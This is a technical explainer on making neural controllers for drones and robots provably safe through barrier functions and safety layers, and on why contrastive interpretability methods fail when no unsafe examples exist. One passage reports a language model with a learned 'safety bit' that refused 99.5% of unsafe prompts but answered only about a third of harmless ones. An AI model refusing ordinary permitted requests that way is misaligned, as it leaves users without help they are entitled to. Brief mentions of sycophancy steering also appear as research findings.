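# Interpretability of neural controllers with built-in safety guarantees

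## How can a neural controller be built so that it cannot break a safety rule?

A neural controller is a neural network that operates a machine, such as a drone, a car or a robot arm, by turning measurements into commands many times a second. Engineers train these networks on recorded examples or by trial and error, but neither method rules out a dangerous command in a situation the training did not cover. Some neural controllers therefore have a built-in guarantee, which means they are constructed so that every command satisfies a stated safety rule, however badly the training went.

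Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Many of its methods compare good behaviour with bad, but a controller that cannot break its safety rule produces no bad behaviour to compare. Researchers can still use other evidence, such as the stage that enforces the rule and the mathematics behind it, but they first need to know how the guarantee works.

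### States, actions and safe sets

A machine's state is the list of quantities that, together with its commands, determines how it will move. A car's state includes its position, speed and heading. An action is a command, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. The controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, is the function that maps the machine's observations to actions.

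A safety rule separates the states a machine may enter from those it may not, and the safe set is the set of states in which the rule holds. A machine can be in the safe set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car on a bend. If the steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second, the car may still be on the road but in a state from which no steering can keep it there. The designer therefore needs a stricter rule that also excludes the states from which an accident is unavoidable.

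Control theorists express this requirement as forward invariance of the set of safe states. A set is forward invariant under a controller if every motion that starts inside it stays inside for all later time. By Nagumo's theorem (1942), a set with a smooth boundary is forward invariant exactly when the machine's motion does not point outward at any boundary point, so checking the boundary is enough.

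That theorem alone is enough to build a safe controller, which lets any other controller run until the machine reaches the boundary and then switches to a backup. Wabersich and colleagues tried this on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that balances on its lower end, with a fixed script of extreme commands in place of a network. The rod stayed within its limits, but near the boundary the torque jumped rapidly back and forth, which is undesirable on real hardware. Barrier functions remove the jumps by slowing the machine before it reaches the boundary.

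### The barrier condition

A barrier function h gives each state a number: positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The barrier condition limits how fast that number may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that passes through zero in place of αh.) Deep inside the safe set, h is large and can drop quickly. Near the boundary it can drop only slowly, and on the boundary it cannot drop at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, then dh/dt = −αh and h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Every motion that obeys the condition stays on or above that curve. Outside the safe set, where h is negative, the condition forces h to rise, so a machine pushed out by a disturbance heads back towards the set.

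The practical value of the condition is that it becomes a test of a single action. For many machines the action enters the law of motion linearly: dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the action. The chain rule then gives dh/dt = ∇h(x)f(x) + ∇h(x)g(x)u. At any one state, everything in this expression except u is fixed, and the barrier condition takes the form

aᵀu ≥ b, with aᵀ = ∇h(x)g(x) and b = −∇h(x)f(x) − αh(x).

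This is one linear inequality that separates allowed actions from forbidden ones. The boundary between them moves as the state changes.

A robot that drives straight at a wall shows the whole mechanism. Let h be its clearance in metres beyond a fixed safety margin. Let the action be its speed v towards the wall, in metres per second, and suppose that the robot takes up the commanded speed at once. Clearance shrinks at the speed of the robot, so dh/dt = −v. With α = 0.5 the barrier condition reads −v ≥ −0.5h, or

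v ≤ 0.5h.

The robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is two metres from the margin, and up to 4 m/s when it is eight metres away. If it starts at 2 m and always drives towards the margin at the limit, it is 0.74 m away after two seconds and 0.27 m away after four, and it never reaches the margin. The constant α, here 0.5, sets how cautious the robot is. With α = 1 every permitted speed would double, and with α = 0.1 the robot would have to drive slowly even when far from the margin.

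Real robots have mass, so their motors control acceleration and change speed only gradually. The action then no longer appears in dh/dt, only in the second derivative of h, so the designer has to apply the barrier construction twice. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) builds such high-order barrier functions into a network, and the result is still a linear inequality in the action. Real controllers also act in steps. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the condition in which each step must preserve at least a fixed fraction of the barrier value: h(next) ≥ (1 − β)h(now), with β between 0 and 1. For the wall robot, steps of 0.1 s and β = 0.05 again give v ≤ 0.5h.

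### The safety layer in closed form

An ordinary network's output is not guaranteed to satisfy the inequality. The most common remedy is a safety layer (called a safety filter in many papers), a final stage of the controller that changes an action only as much as the safety rule requires. The network outputs the proposed action, u₀, and the layer outputs the executed action, u, which goes to the machine. The difference u − u₀ is the correction.

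For a single constraint aᵀu ≥ b, a few lines of algebra give the layer exactly. It should return the allowed action nearest to u₀. If aᵀu₀ ≥ b, that is u₀ itself. Otherwise the nearest allowed action lies on the dividing line, where aᵀu = b. The vector a is perpendicular to this line, so the shortest way there runs along a, and u = u₀ + λa for some number λ. Putting this into aᵀu = b gives aᵀu₀ + λ‖a‖² = b, and hence λ = (b − aᵀu₀)/‖a‖². The layer is therefore:

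- u = u₀, if aᵀu₀ ≥ b;
- u = u₀ + (b − aᵀu₀)a/‖a‖², otherwise.

The bracket is the amount by which the proposed action misses the constraint, and a/‖a‖² converts that shortfall into a change of action. Whenever the layer intervenes, the executed action satisfies the constraint with equality, so the constraint is binding. Its multiplier, λ, measures how strongly the constraint pushed the action.

The wall rule fits this form with a = −1 and b = −0.5h. Suppose the network proposes 3 m/s at h = 2 m. Then b = −1 and aᵀu₀ = −3, so the shortfall is 2, the layer adds −2, and the robot drives at 1 m/s. At h = 8 m the limit is 4 m/s, so the same proposal passes unchanged. If the network kept proposing 3 m/s, the robot would drive at that speed until h fell to 6 m, and after that the layer alone would determine its speed.

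When an action has several components, the correction has a direction as well as a size. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two outputs, where the first must be at least as large as the second, so a = (1, −1) and b = 0. The layer changes the proposal (3, 5) to (4, 4), raising the first output and lowering the second, although a designer might have expected it to change only one.

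### Where the guarantee can sit

Engineers have built the safety guarantee into different parts of the controller. Its location matters for interpretability because it determines whether there is a proposed action separate from the executed one.

| Construction | Where the guarantee sits | Is there a separate proposed action? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection after the network | In a last stage that moves the output to an allowed value | Yes, the network's raw output |
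| Barrier-function layer | In a last stage that enforces barrier conditions, some of whose terms the network sets | Yes, along with the terms that set the caution |
| Constraints on the weights | In the network's own parameters | No |
| Shield | In a list of allowed actions for each state | Yes, if the shield overrides a choice the network has made |
| Proof after training | In a mathematical proof about the finished network | No |

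HardNet, by Min and Azizan, extends the kind of projection just derived to several linear constraints at once and keeps a closed formula. The formula requires the constraints to be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the action has components, although each may have both an upper and a lower bound. With several constraints, the correction can be larger than necessary, because HardNet moves the proposed action parallel to the boundaries of the constraints it already satisfies until the violated ones hold. The size of the correction therefore sometimes overstates how much the action had to change to be safe.

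Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated vehicle that had to steer past two elliptical obstacles at the lowest cost, where cost combines distance from the goal with control effort. HardNet, which guarantees the barrier conditions, never violated them and had a mean cost of 519. A safety layer around a simple controller that ignored the obstacles also prevented violations, but the cost was 948. The networks without a guarantee had lower costs, 422 for a plain network and 480 for one whose training penalised violations, but both violated the conditions. HardNet's network trains with its safety layer in place and can optimise the whole trajectory, whereas the wrapped controller can only stay close to its original commands.

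For some sets of allowed outputs, no closed formula is available. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex sets in general, which are sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points. It searches for the nearest allowed output by alternating between two simpler projections. After a finite number of rounds, the output satisfies equality constraints exactly but only approximates the true projection. More rounds bring it as close as the designer likes, so the guarantee is that the output stays within a tolerance.

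The set of allowed actions may not be convex. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but averaging the two actions would cause a collision. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) describes the allowed set as a union of convex pieces and trains a second network to estimate which piece is nearest to the proposed action. The controller then projects the action onto that piece, so a poor estimate makes the correction larger than necessary but the resulting action is still safe.

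BarrierNet is the best-known barrier-function layer. Its network outputs a reference action and positive factors that multiply the α terms in the barrier condition, and a small optimisation problem then determines the executed action. In the wall example, the network could set the limit to 0.5h in one situation and 0.8h in another. The guarantee would still hold, since both limits are zero at h = 0. Xiao and colleagues added these factors because fixed barrier conditions can keep a machine much further from obstacles than necessary. The factors also help interpretability, because an investigator can read how cautious the barrier was at each moment as well as what action the network proposed.

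Later work has reduced the computation that barrier layers need and applied them to larger systems. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, also let a network set the caution term, which must be zero at the boundary, and they remove the need to solve the optimisation problem at run time. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, trained controllers with barrier layers for simulated systems with up to 1,200 state and 400 action dimensions, such as a group of 100 quadcopters. Earlier attempts to train the network and layer together had typically handled no more than 16 state dimensions.

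Other methods build the guarantee into the network itself. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, translate the barrier condition into a constraint on selected weights and change those weights as the network runs. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) describes a method that projects the output-layer weights during training, so that the network always belongs to a family of safe controllers. In both cases the network's output is executed directly, so there is no correction to examine.

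A shield is a safety layer that engineers compute in advance as a list of allowed actions for each state. In one common arrangement, a backup controller takes over whenever the network's choice is unsafe, and the system records the rejected choice as the proposed action. Min and Azizan object that this separates learning from enforcement and often reduces performance.

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and prove that it is safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use the example of adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another that drives at constant speed. They start from a control envelope, which specifies the permissible accelerations at each distance and relative speed. A theorem prover establishes that any controller that stays within the envelope avoids collisions indefinitely. The envelope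 is then used to derive a formula that relates each situation to its permissible accelerations, and a verification program checks whether the network's output satisfies this formula for every input in the range that the proof covers. If it does, the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network. Otherwise, the program can map the regions where the network fails, and engineers can use the map to retrain it.

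If a trained network fails the check, designers can alternate training and checking until it passes. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports success after 625 iterations on a double integrator, a point mass that a force pushes along a line. Chung and Kousik note that this kind of repair is not guaranteed to succeed. A safety layer avoids that risk because it works with any network, including an untrained one.

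### What every guarantee assumes

All of these guarantees are theorems with premises, and four premises recur.

The model of the machine must be correct, because the numbers a and b depend on the law of motion. If the robot moves differently from the model, the layer enforces the wrong inequality. The cruise-control proof, for instance, covers a car in front that keeps a constant speed, but not one that brakes.

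The state estimate must also be correct. Wabersich and colleagues assume throughout that the controller can measure the state directly and continuously. A wall robot whose sensor reads 8 m when the clearance is 2 m will accept an unsafe proposed speed of 3 m/s, even though the algebra is correct.

The barrier must also be valid, meaning that in every state of the safe set the machine can perform some action that satisfies the condition. This is easy to get wrong when motors and brakes have limits. Suppose the robot can shed only 1 m/s of speed each second. Ten metres from the margin, the rule permits 5 m/s, but the robot needs 12.5 m to stop from that speed. According to Wabersich and colleagues, there is still no established general method for finding barrier functions under such limits. Designers can be cautious and choose a smaller safe set, but this makes the controller more restrictive.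 In the pendulum example, the safe set from the barrier function was notably smaller than the one from a numerical method that required more computation.

Finally, at least one action must satisfy all the constraints. Two individually valid barrier functions can conflict, as when a wall ahead requires the robot to slow down and a vehicle behind requires it to keep moving. Min and Azizan assume that an allowed action exists, as do Zhao and colleagues. *PoSafeNet* (2026) treats such conflicts as common and proposes ranking the constraints and enforcing them in order of priority.

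### Why a safe controller still needs explaining

The guarantee covers only this one rule and does not ensure that the robot does anything useful. A robot that stands still in front of the wall always satisfies v ≤ 0.5h.

Findeisen and colleagues tested a safety layer on a simulated drone in narrow mazes. A neural network used laser range measurements to propose accelerations, and the layer moved each proposal into an ellipse of allowed accelerations. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall, while flights with the layer never touched a wall but also never reached the goal.

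Training did not remove the problem entirely. With a small training set of 10,000 examples, a network trained together with the layer reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights, compared with 60 for a network that received the layer only after training. With larger training sets, adding the layer afterwards gave slightly more arrivals. In one flight that Findeisen and colleagues analyse, the drone came to rest at a bend because the layer had reduced the proposed acceleration to zero. The laser scan then stayed the same, so the network kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept reducing it to zero. Repairing such a stall requires knowing what the network proposed and how the layer changed it, which cannot be determined from the executed action alone, a steady zero.

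Excessive caution is harder to spot than a standstill, because a count of the layer's corrections includes both averted crashes and harmless actions that the layer trimmed. Even after the network had trained on the full set of about 83,000 examples, the layer corrected roughly two fifths of the drone's proposals. Some interventions were plainly necessary. On a further set of mazes, a network trained without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights, and adding the layer to the same weights prevented every contact. But although an acceleration inside the ellipse keeps the drone clear of the walls, one outside it need not lead to a collision. Most of the trained network's rejected proposals were only just outside the ellipse, typically by about 2%.

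The last limit is that a guarantee holds only under its assumptions. The drone's guarantee covers its nominal motion, which is its motion without wind. When Findeisen and colleagues added sideways gusts, some flights left the region of free space that the layer was supposed to keep them in. Every acceleration still satisfied the constraint, so a log of constraint violations would have been empty.

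## Why do methods that compare safe and unsafe behaviour fail here?

A contrastive method needs examples both with and without a property, so it cannot work when the log of violations is empty. To find what represents rudeness in a chatbot, for instance, a researcher collects rude and polite replies and compares the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes each reply. Studying safety the same way would require a set of unsafe actions.

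### How contrastive methods work

The simplest contrastive method subtracts one average from another. Let z(x) be the list of activations at one layer of the network when it processes the input x. The researcher averages z over N₊ positive examples, which have the property, and over N₋ negative examples, which lack it. The difference of means is

v = (1/N₊) Σ₊ z(x) − (1/N₋) Σ₋ z(x)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can measure how far a new example's activations lie along v. They can also change the network's behaviour by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it runs, which is called activation steering.

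Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied the subtraction to matched pairs. They gave a chat model with no built-in guarantee the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of an answer that displays some behaviour, such as hallucination, and once by the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at the letter, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a vector for the behaviour. Since both halves of a pair share the question, its topic and wording largely cancel out, which leaves the behaviour. Adding the hallucination vector to the 13-billion-parameter model raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The sycophancy vector worked less well, since adding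 it slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

A logistic probe uses the same two classes but learns the direction by training. It estimates the probability that an example is positive as σ(w·z + c), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here w holds one weight per activation, and the constant c is the bias. Training reduces the logistic loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−(w·z + c))) for a positive example and ln(1 + e^(w·z + c)) for a negative one. Reducing this loss means raising w·z + c for positive examples and lowering it for negative ones. Both are possible only if w points in a direction that separates the classes, which is why w is informative.

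### What happens when the unsafe class is empty

The wall robot, with its speed limit of 0.5h, provides a numerical example of the failure. Suppose that its network receives the clearance h and an operator's requested speed r, always proposes r, and has activations z = (h, r). The operator requests 3 m/s at clearances of 2, 4, 8 and 10 m. The robot drives at 1, 2, 3 and 3 m/s, so all four steps are safe.

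The mean activation of the safe steps is (6, 3). There are no unsafe steps, so computing their mean would require dividing by zero, and v is undefined. Contrastive activation addition fails in the same way, because without negative examples there are no pairs to average. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) restricts its definition to non-empty positive and negative pools. If a programmer sets the missing mean to zero, the formula returns v = (6, 3), which is just the robot's average activation.

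The probe's failure is harder to notice, because training still returns weights. With only positive examples, the loss always falls as w·z + c rises. If w is zero, the loss on every example is ln(1 + e^(−c)), which is 0.69 at c = 0, 0.0067 at c = 5 and 0.00005 at c = 10. Raising the bias c alone can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Any other w would do equally well with a large enough bias, so the data do not favour one direction over another. If training penalises large weights, the best w is exactly zero.

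Some versions of the probe have no bias, such as the one in Xu, Mei and colleagues' (2025) description of EasySteer, a software framework for steering language models. Without a bias, the loss approaches zero as w grows longer in any direction for which w·z is positive on all the examples. For the wall robot, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all qualify, although the first measures clearance and the second measures the requested speed. If training starts from w = 0, the first step is along (6, 3), which is again the average activation. In each case the probe classifies every recorded step correctly, so we can't tell from its 100% accuracy that it has learned nothing about safety.

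### How far current methods depend on paired examples

Recent steering methods have mostly improved the calculation but still compare two classes of examples. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AUSteer, which changes at most 100 individual activations in a language model, where earlier methods change hundreds or thousands. It chooses them by counting how often each activation is higher in the positive example than in the negative one, across up to 1,000 contrastive pairs. Activations that are consistently higher or consistently lower get high scores. On one 7-billion-parameter chat model, the method raised average accuracy on five reasoning and arithmetic tasks from 56.0% to 61.3%. Using 300 to 500 pairs gave results comparable to using 1,000, but without any pairs the score is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero.

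Feng, Li and colleagues state that almost all activation steering methods require contrastive samples. They concede that this reliance is "an inherent limitation of existing activation-steering methods" and leave its removal to future work. They also defend the practice, arguing that researchers can easily make contrastive pairs by attaching a wrong answer to a question.

That defence holds for language models but not for controllers. A language model can process text that it would never have written, so a researcher can paste in a bad answer and record the activations. In the multiple-choice experiments, the model only had to process the hallucinating answer, not choose it. A controller takes measurements as input and outputs an action, so researchers cannot give the wall robot's network an excessive executed speed as input unless its inputs include past actions. They can construct other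 kinds of counterexample for controllers, which a later section covers, but these take more work than attaching a wrong answer.

Other work from 2026 relaxes the pairing but still needs examples of both classes. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) starts from separate positive and negative sets and matches each positive activation to the nearest negative one. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) splits pairs into single examples labelled +1 or −1 for methods that need labels, such as logistic regression. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains of 9 to 11 percentage points over plain contrastive addition on three behaviours when instructions discouraged the behaviour, but it still builds its vectors from answers that do and do not show the behaviour.

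*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) allows the negative set to consist of random contexts instead of opposites. However, a controller with a guarantee also acts safely in random situations, so any difference between the two sets would reflect how the researcher selected the situations. A researcher can also compare two networks. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs identical prompts through a language model before and after fine-tuning and averages the change in activations. The equivalent for a controller would be a comparison with a twin trained without the safety layer. This comparison is well defined, but it measures what the training changed, which may include much besides safety.

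A few methods need no set of negative examples. EasySteer can use a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, if the user finds a direction whose description matches the concept. *UniSteer* (2026) trains on activations paired with text descriptions, but if every activation were described as "safe", the descriptions would not distinguish between them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses a language model's vocabulary to read phrases such as "black hole" from its activations, but a controller that outputs speeds or torques has no such vocabulary. None of the language models in these studies had a built-in safety guarantee.

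### The same failure as a theorem

Other research explains a network's output in terms of its inputs, using proof instead of statistics. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines such explanations for neural controllers and computes them for two navigation tasks, one on an abstract grid and one with a robot. The networks in both tasks had no built-in safety guarantee. The definitions also apply to a yes-or-no property of the action, such as whether it is safe.

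Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the controller's inputs, let P(x) indicate whether the property holds at x, and let x* be the input that actually occurred.

- A set S of inputs is sufficient if P(x) = P(x*) for every possible x that agrees with x* on S. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it.
- A set C of inputs is contrastive if some possible x differs from x* only on C and has P(x) ≠ P(x*). A contrastive explanation is a contrastive set with no smaller contrastive set inside it.

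A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, answers "why?", while a contrastive explanation answers "why not otherwise?" by identifying inputs whose change could flip the property.

Without its safety layer, the wall robot drives at whatever speed the operator requests. If the clearance can be 2 or 8 m and the requested speed 0.5 or 3 m/s, only the combination of 3 m/s and 2 m breaks the limit of 0.5h. When the request is 3 m/s at 8 m, the sufficient reason for the robot's safety is the clearance, since both requests are acceptable at 8 m. The clearance is also the contrastive explanation, because the same request would break the limit at 2 m. When the request is 0.5 m/s at 8 m, there are two sufficient reasons, since the clearance and the low request each guarantee safety on their own. The only contrastive explanation then contains both inputs, because both must change to cause a violation.

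Now put the safety layer back, so that the robot drives at r or 0.5h, whichever is lower. P(x) is then true for every possible x, and the rest follows from the definitions:

1. Every possible x agrees with x* on the empty set, because there is nothing to agree on. P has the same value at all of them, so the empty set is sufficient.
2. No set is smaller than the empty set, so it is a sufficient reason. Every other sufficient set has the empty set inside it, so there is no other sufficient reason.
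3. A contrastive explanation requires a possible x at which P is false. None exists, so there is no contrastive explanation.

The empty set of inputs is therefore a sufficient reason for an action being safe. Conversely, if the empty set is sufficient, P has the same value everywhere. An empty sufficient reason for a safe action is thus equivalent to the safety guarantee. It is correct, but it is the same for every action the controller takes.

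A theorem proved by Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* leads to the same conclusion. The sufficient reasons are exactly the smallest sets that contain at least one input from every contrastive explanation. When there are no contrastive explanations, the empty set meets that requirement trivially. Marques-Silva's survey of the field, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), excludes this case by assuming that the function to be explained is not constant.

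This proof depends on what counts as possible. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) studies how explanations change when constraints rule out some combinations of inputs, and a safety guarantee depends on such constraints. If we no longer assume that the wall robot's sensor is right, the true clearance and the sensor reading become separate inputs, each 2 or 8 m. When both are 2 m and the request is 3 m/s, the layer limits the robot to 1 m/s, which is safe. If the sensor had read 8 m instead, the layer would have allowed 3 m/s, three times the safe limit. The sensor reading is now the contrastive explanation and the only sufficient reason, because a reading of 2 m keeps the speed within the limit at either clearance. So "why was this safe?" has an answer again once the domain includes cases where the guarantee's assumptions fail, and the answer identifies the assumption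 that safety depended on.

### Which comparisons remain

The proof applies only to properties that hold for every input. Much else about a safe controller varies from step to step, and at least four comparisons are still possible.

| Comparison | Wall example | Does it need a separate proposed action? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous against harmless situations | 2 m from the margin against 20 m | No |
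| Proposed actions that would break the safety rule against those that would not | 3 m/s at 0.2 m, which would cross the margin within 0.1 s, against 3 m/s at 2 m, which would not | Yes |
| Corrected against uncorrected steps | 3 m/s cut to 1 m/s at 2 m, against 3 m/s left unchanged at 8 m | Yes |
| One safe action against another | 1 m/s at 2 m against 0.5 m/s at 2 m | No |

The first comparison labels the situation, so it does not matter that the controller always responds safely. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) used labels of this kind, marking prompts as safe or unsafe, to train an internal "safety bit" that makes a language model either help or refuse. The bit is a learned classifier and provides no guarantee. On a standard test, the model refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts but answered only about a third of the harmless ones. For the wall robot, the designer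 has to decide how little clearance counts as dangerous. Because clearance is a continuous quantity, a probe can instead be trained to predict its value without dividing it into classes, as a later section explains.

The second and third comparisons are easy to confuse, but they differ because the layer corrects many proposals that would do no immediate harm. At 3 m/s the robot covers 0.3 m in a 0.1 s step, so the proposal would break the rule within one step only if the clearance were below 0.3 m, but the layer begins to correct it at 6 m. The two labels agree if the researcher looks two seconds ahead. The limit v ≤ 0.5h is equivalent to h/v ≥ 2, so the robot must always be at least two seconds from the margin at its current speed. A correction therefore marks a proposal that would take the robot past the margin if the robot kept it up for two seconds. Anyone who treats corrections as averted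 collisions is using this two-second horizon, perhaps without knowing it.

Both comparisons need enough examples on each side. The drone that Findeisen and colleagues tested would have supplied them, since the safety layer still corrected many of its proposals after training. If a network learned to propose only acceptable actions, its proposals would contain no unsafe examples, just as the executed actions already contain none.

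The result of a comparison also depends on what the researcher holds constant. In the four recorded steps, the layer corrected the robot at 2 and 4 m but not at 8 and 10 m. The mean activations are (3, 3) for corrected steps and (9, 3) for uncorrected ones, so their difference lies entirely along the clearance axis. Comparing near with far situations would give the same direction, so the researcher could not tell whether it represents "correction" or just "near the wall". If the researcher adds a step at 2 m with a requested speed of 0.5 m/s, which the layer does not correct, and compares it with the corrected step at the same clearance, the difference is (0, 2.5), entirely along the requested-speed axis. Each direction correctly describes only one of the two conditions that together cause a correction.

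Evidence from language models suggests that this choice of examples matters. Bodin and colleagues built seven steering vectors for refusal, each from a different dataset but always from 128 refusals and 128 compliant replies. They scored each vector by the share of prompts whose outcome it could flip at some steering strength, and on one model the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by answer letter, A or B, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. An unbalanced set of controller recordings could likewise yield a direction for brightness or time of day.

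Feng, Gambardella and colleagues also trained their model on identical prompts with the bit set each way. The bit sits halfway through the network, so flipping it changes the activations that follow. A safety layer, however, sits after the network, so switching it off for one step may change the executed action but does not change the network's activations in that step. To learn about corrections from activations, a researcher therefore has to compare different steps.

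The last comparison is about why the controller took one safe action and not another, and here the formal definitions again give real answers. Suppose the wall robot is at 2 m, the operator requests 3 m/s, and the robot drives at 1 m/s. With 8 m of clearance it would have driven at 3 m/s, and with a request of 0.5 m/s it would have driven at 0.5 m/s. Each input on its own is therefore a contrastive explanation for the speed of 1 m/s, and the sufficient reason consists of both. Computing such reasons is harder for a real network with many inputs and continuous actions, which is covered in a later section. But this comparison makes sense for every construction in the previous section, including networks whose guarantee lies in their weights or in a proof. Those networks have no separate proposed action, so they allow only this comparison and the one between situations.

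## Is it the network or the safety layer that keeps the system safe?

When the wall robot slows down in front of the wall, either the network proposed the lower speed, or it proposed 3 m/s all the way and the safety layer reduced it. The executed speeds are the same in both cases, so an explanation based only on those speeds could easily credit the wrong part of the controller.

The most direct test is to remove the safety layer, carry out the network's proposed actions unchanged and measure what happens. Without the layer, the guarantee no longer holds, so researchers mostly run this test in simulation. The test doesn't apply to systems that have no separate layer. If the guarantee comes from the weights or from a proof, the network itself keeps the machine safe.

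In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) applied this test to 880 networks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. They trained some networks without a safety layer and others behind one of four types, then tested each with the layer on and off. They concluded that training with a layer "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

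### What happens when the layer comes off

The clearest figures come from *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025). A simulated robot had to cross a two-dimensional world to a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. Like the wall robot, it commanded its velocity directly, and its safety layer used the closed formula from the first section. Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the network, with and without the layer and with and without an extra reward for safe proposals, and measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

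| Training | Success with the layer on | Success with the layer off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither layer nor safety reward | not reported | 51.4% |
| Layer only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Layer and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two networks that trained behind the safety layer look almost identical with it on, but when it is removed, one loses 60 percentage points and the other loses 6. The network that trained with the layer alone even did worse than the one that trained with no protection. A likely reason is that the basic reward in all four versions included a penalty for collisions. The unprotected network hit obstacles during training and learned from the penalty, whereas behind the layer there were hardly any collisions to learn from.

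The safety reward makes up for this because it depends on the proposed action. In the notation of the first section, where the barrier condition is aᵀu ≥ b, u₀ is the proposed action and u the executed one, it is

100 × [min(aᵀu₀ − b, 0) + exp(−‖u₀ − u‖²/σ²) − 1], with σ = 0.5.

The first term is zero if the proposal satisfies the barrier condition and minus the shortfall otherwise. The exponential minus 1 is zero when there is no correction and approaches −1 as the correction grows.

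Suppose the wall robot proposes 3 m/s at 2 m, where the limit is 1 m/s. The shortfall and the correction are both 2, so the bracket is about −2 − 1 = −3 and the network loses 300 points. In Yang and colleagues' task, a full-speed step towards the goal earns only 20. A proposal of 1 m/s would have lost no points. Without the safety reward, proposals of 1, 3 and 30 m/s are all executed at 1 m/s and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first.

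The table also separates the effect of the reward from that of the layer. A network trained with the safety reward alone succeeded in 91.9% of environments, and adding the layer during training raised this only to 92.7%. Nearly all of what the network learned about avoiding obstacles therefore came from the reward. The gap was wider when random noise disturbed the robot's velocity, with success rates of 87.6% for the reward alone and 91.7% with the layer added.

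Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both the network and the safety layer, and ran it without the layer. The robot climbed stairs and steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. But without the layer, the network usually behaves safely and is no longer guaranteed to.

Success here means reaching the goal, so the success rate does not measure safety violations. A robot that misses the goal may have hit something or run out of time, and the rate does not distinguish between the two.

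A drone experiment shows how far performance and safety can diverge. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) had a simulated quadcopter follow a figure-eight, with a maximum score of 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so following the path perfectly would break them. The safety layer planned ahead to check that each action the network proposed left the drone a safe way to continue. During training, the network lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction the safety layer made.

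When trained with a weak penalty, the drone scored 212.6 with the safety layer on and 11.2 with it off. With a penalty 100 times as strong, it averaged 210.7 either way, so it no longer needed the layer to score well. Every network in the experiment still violated the constraints when the layer was off, though stronger penalties led to fewer violations. Networks trained without the layer scored higher with it off, presumably because they could then follow the path outside the limits.

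### Why training can leave safety to the layer

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls it action aliasing when many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. In the earlier example, where the first output must be at least as large as the second, the layer changes (3, 5), (2, 6) and (0, 8) to (4, 4). A reward that depends only on the executed action is therefore the same for all three proposals, even though (0, 8) violates the constraint by much more than (3, 5).

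It might seem that training through the layer would help. Here the designer treats the layer as part of the network and calculates how a small change in the proposal would alter the executed action. When the constraint is binding, differentiating the closed formula gives

∂u/∂u₀ = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this by a gives zero. Moving the proposal towards the boundary or away from it therefore has no effect on the executed action, and the network gets no signal to move back. For the wall robot, the whole derivative is 1 − 1 = 0.

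Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm when the network is trained through the safety layer than when the layer is treated as part of the robot's environment. The usual remedy is again to penalize the correction or the violation. With a suitable penalty, training through the layer performed as well as or better than the other method on a range of tasks.

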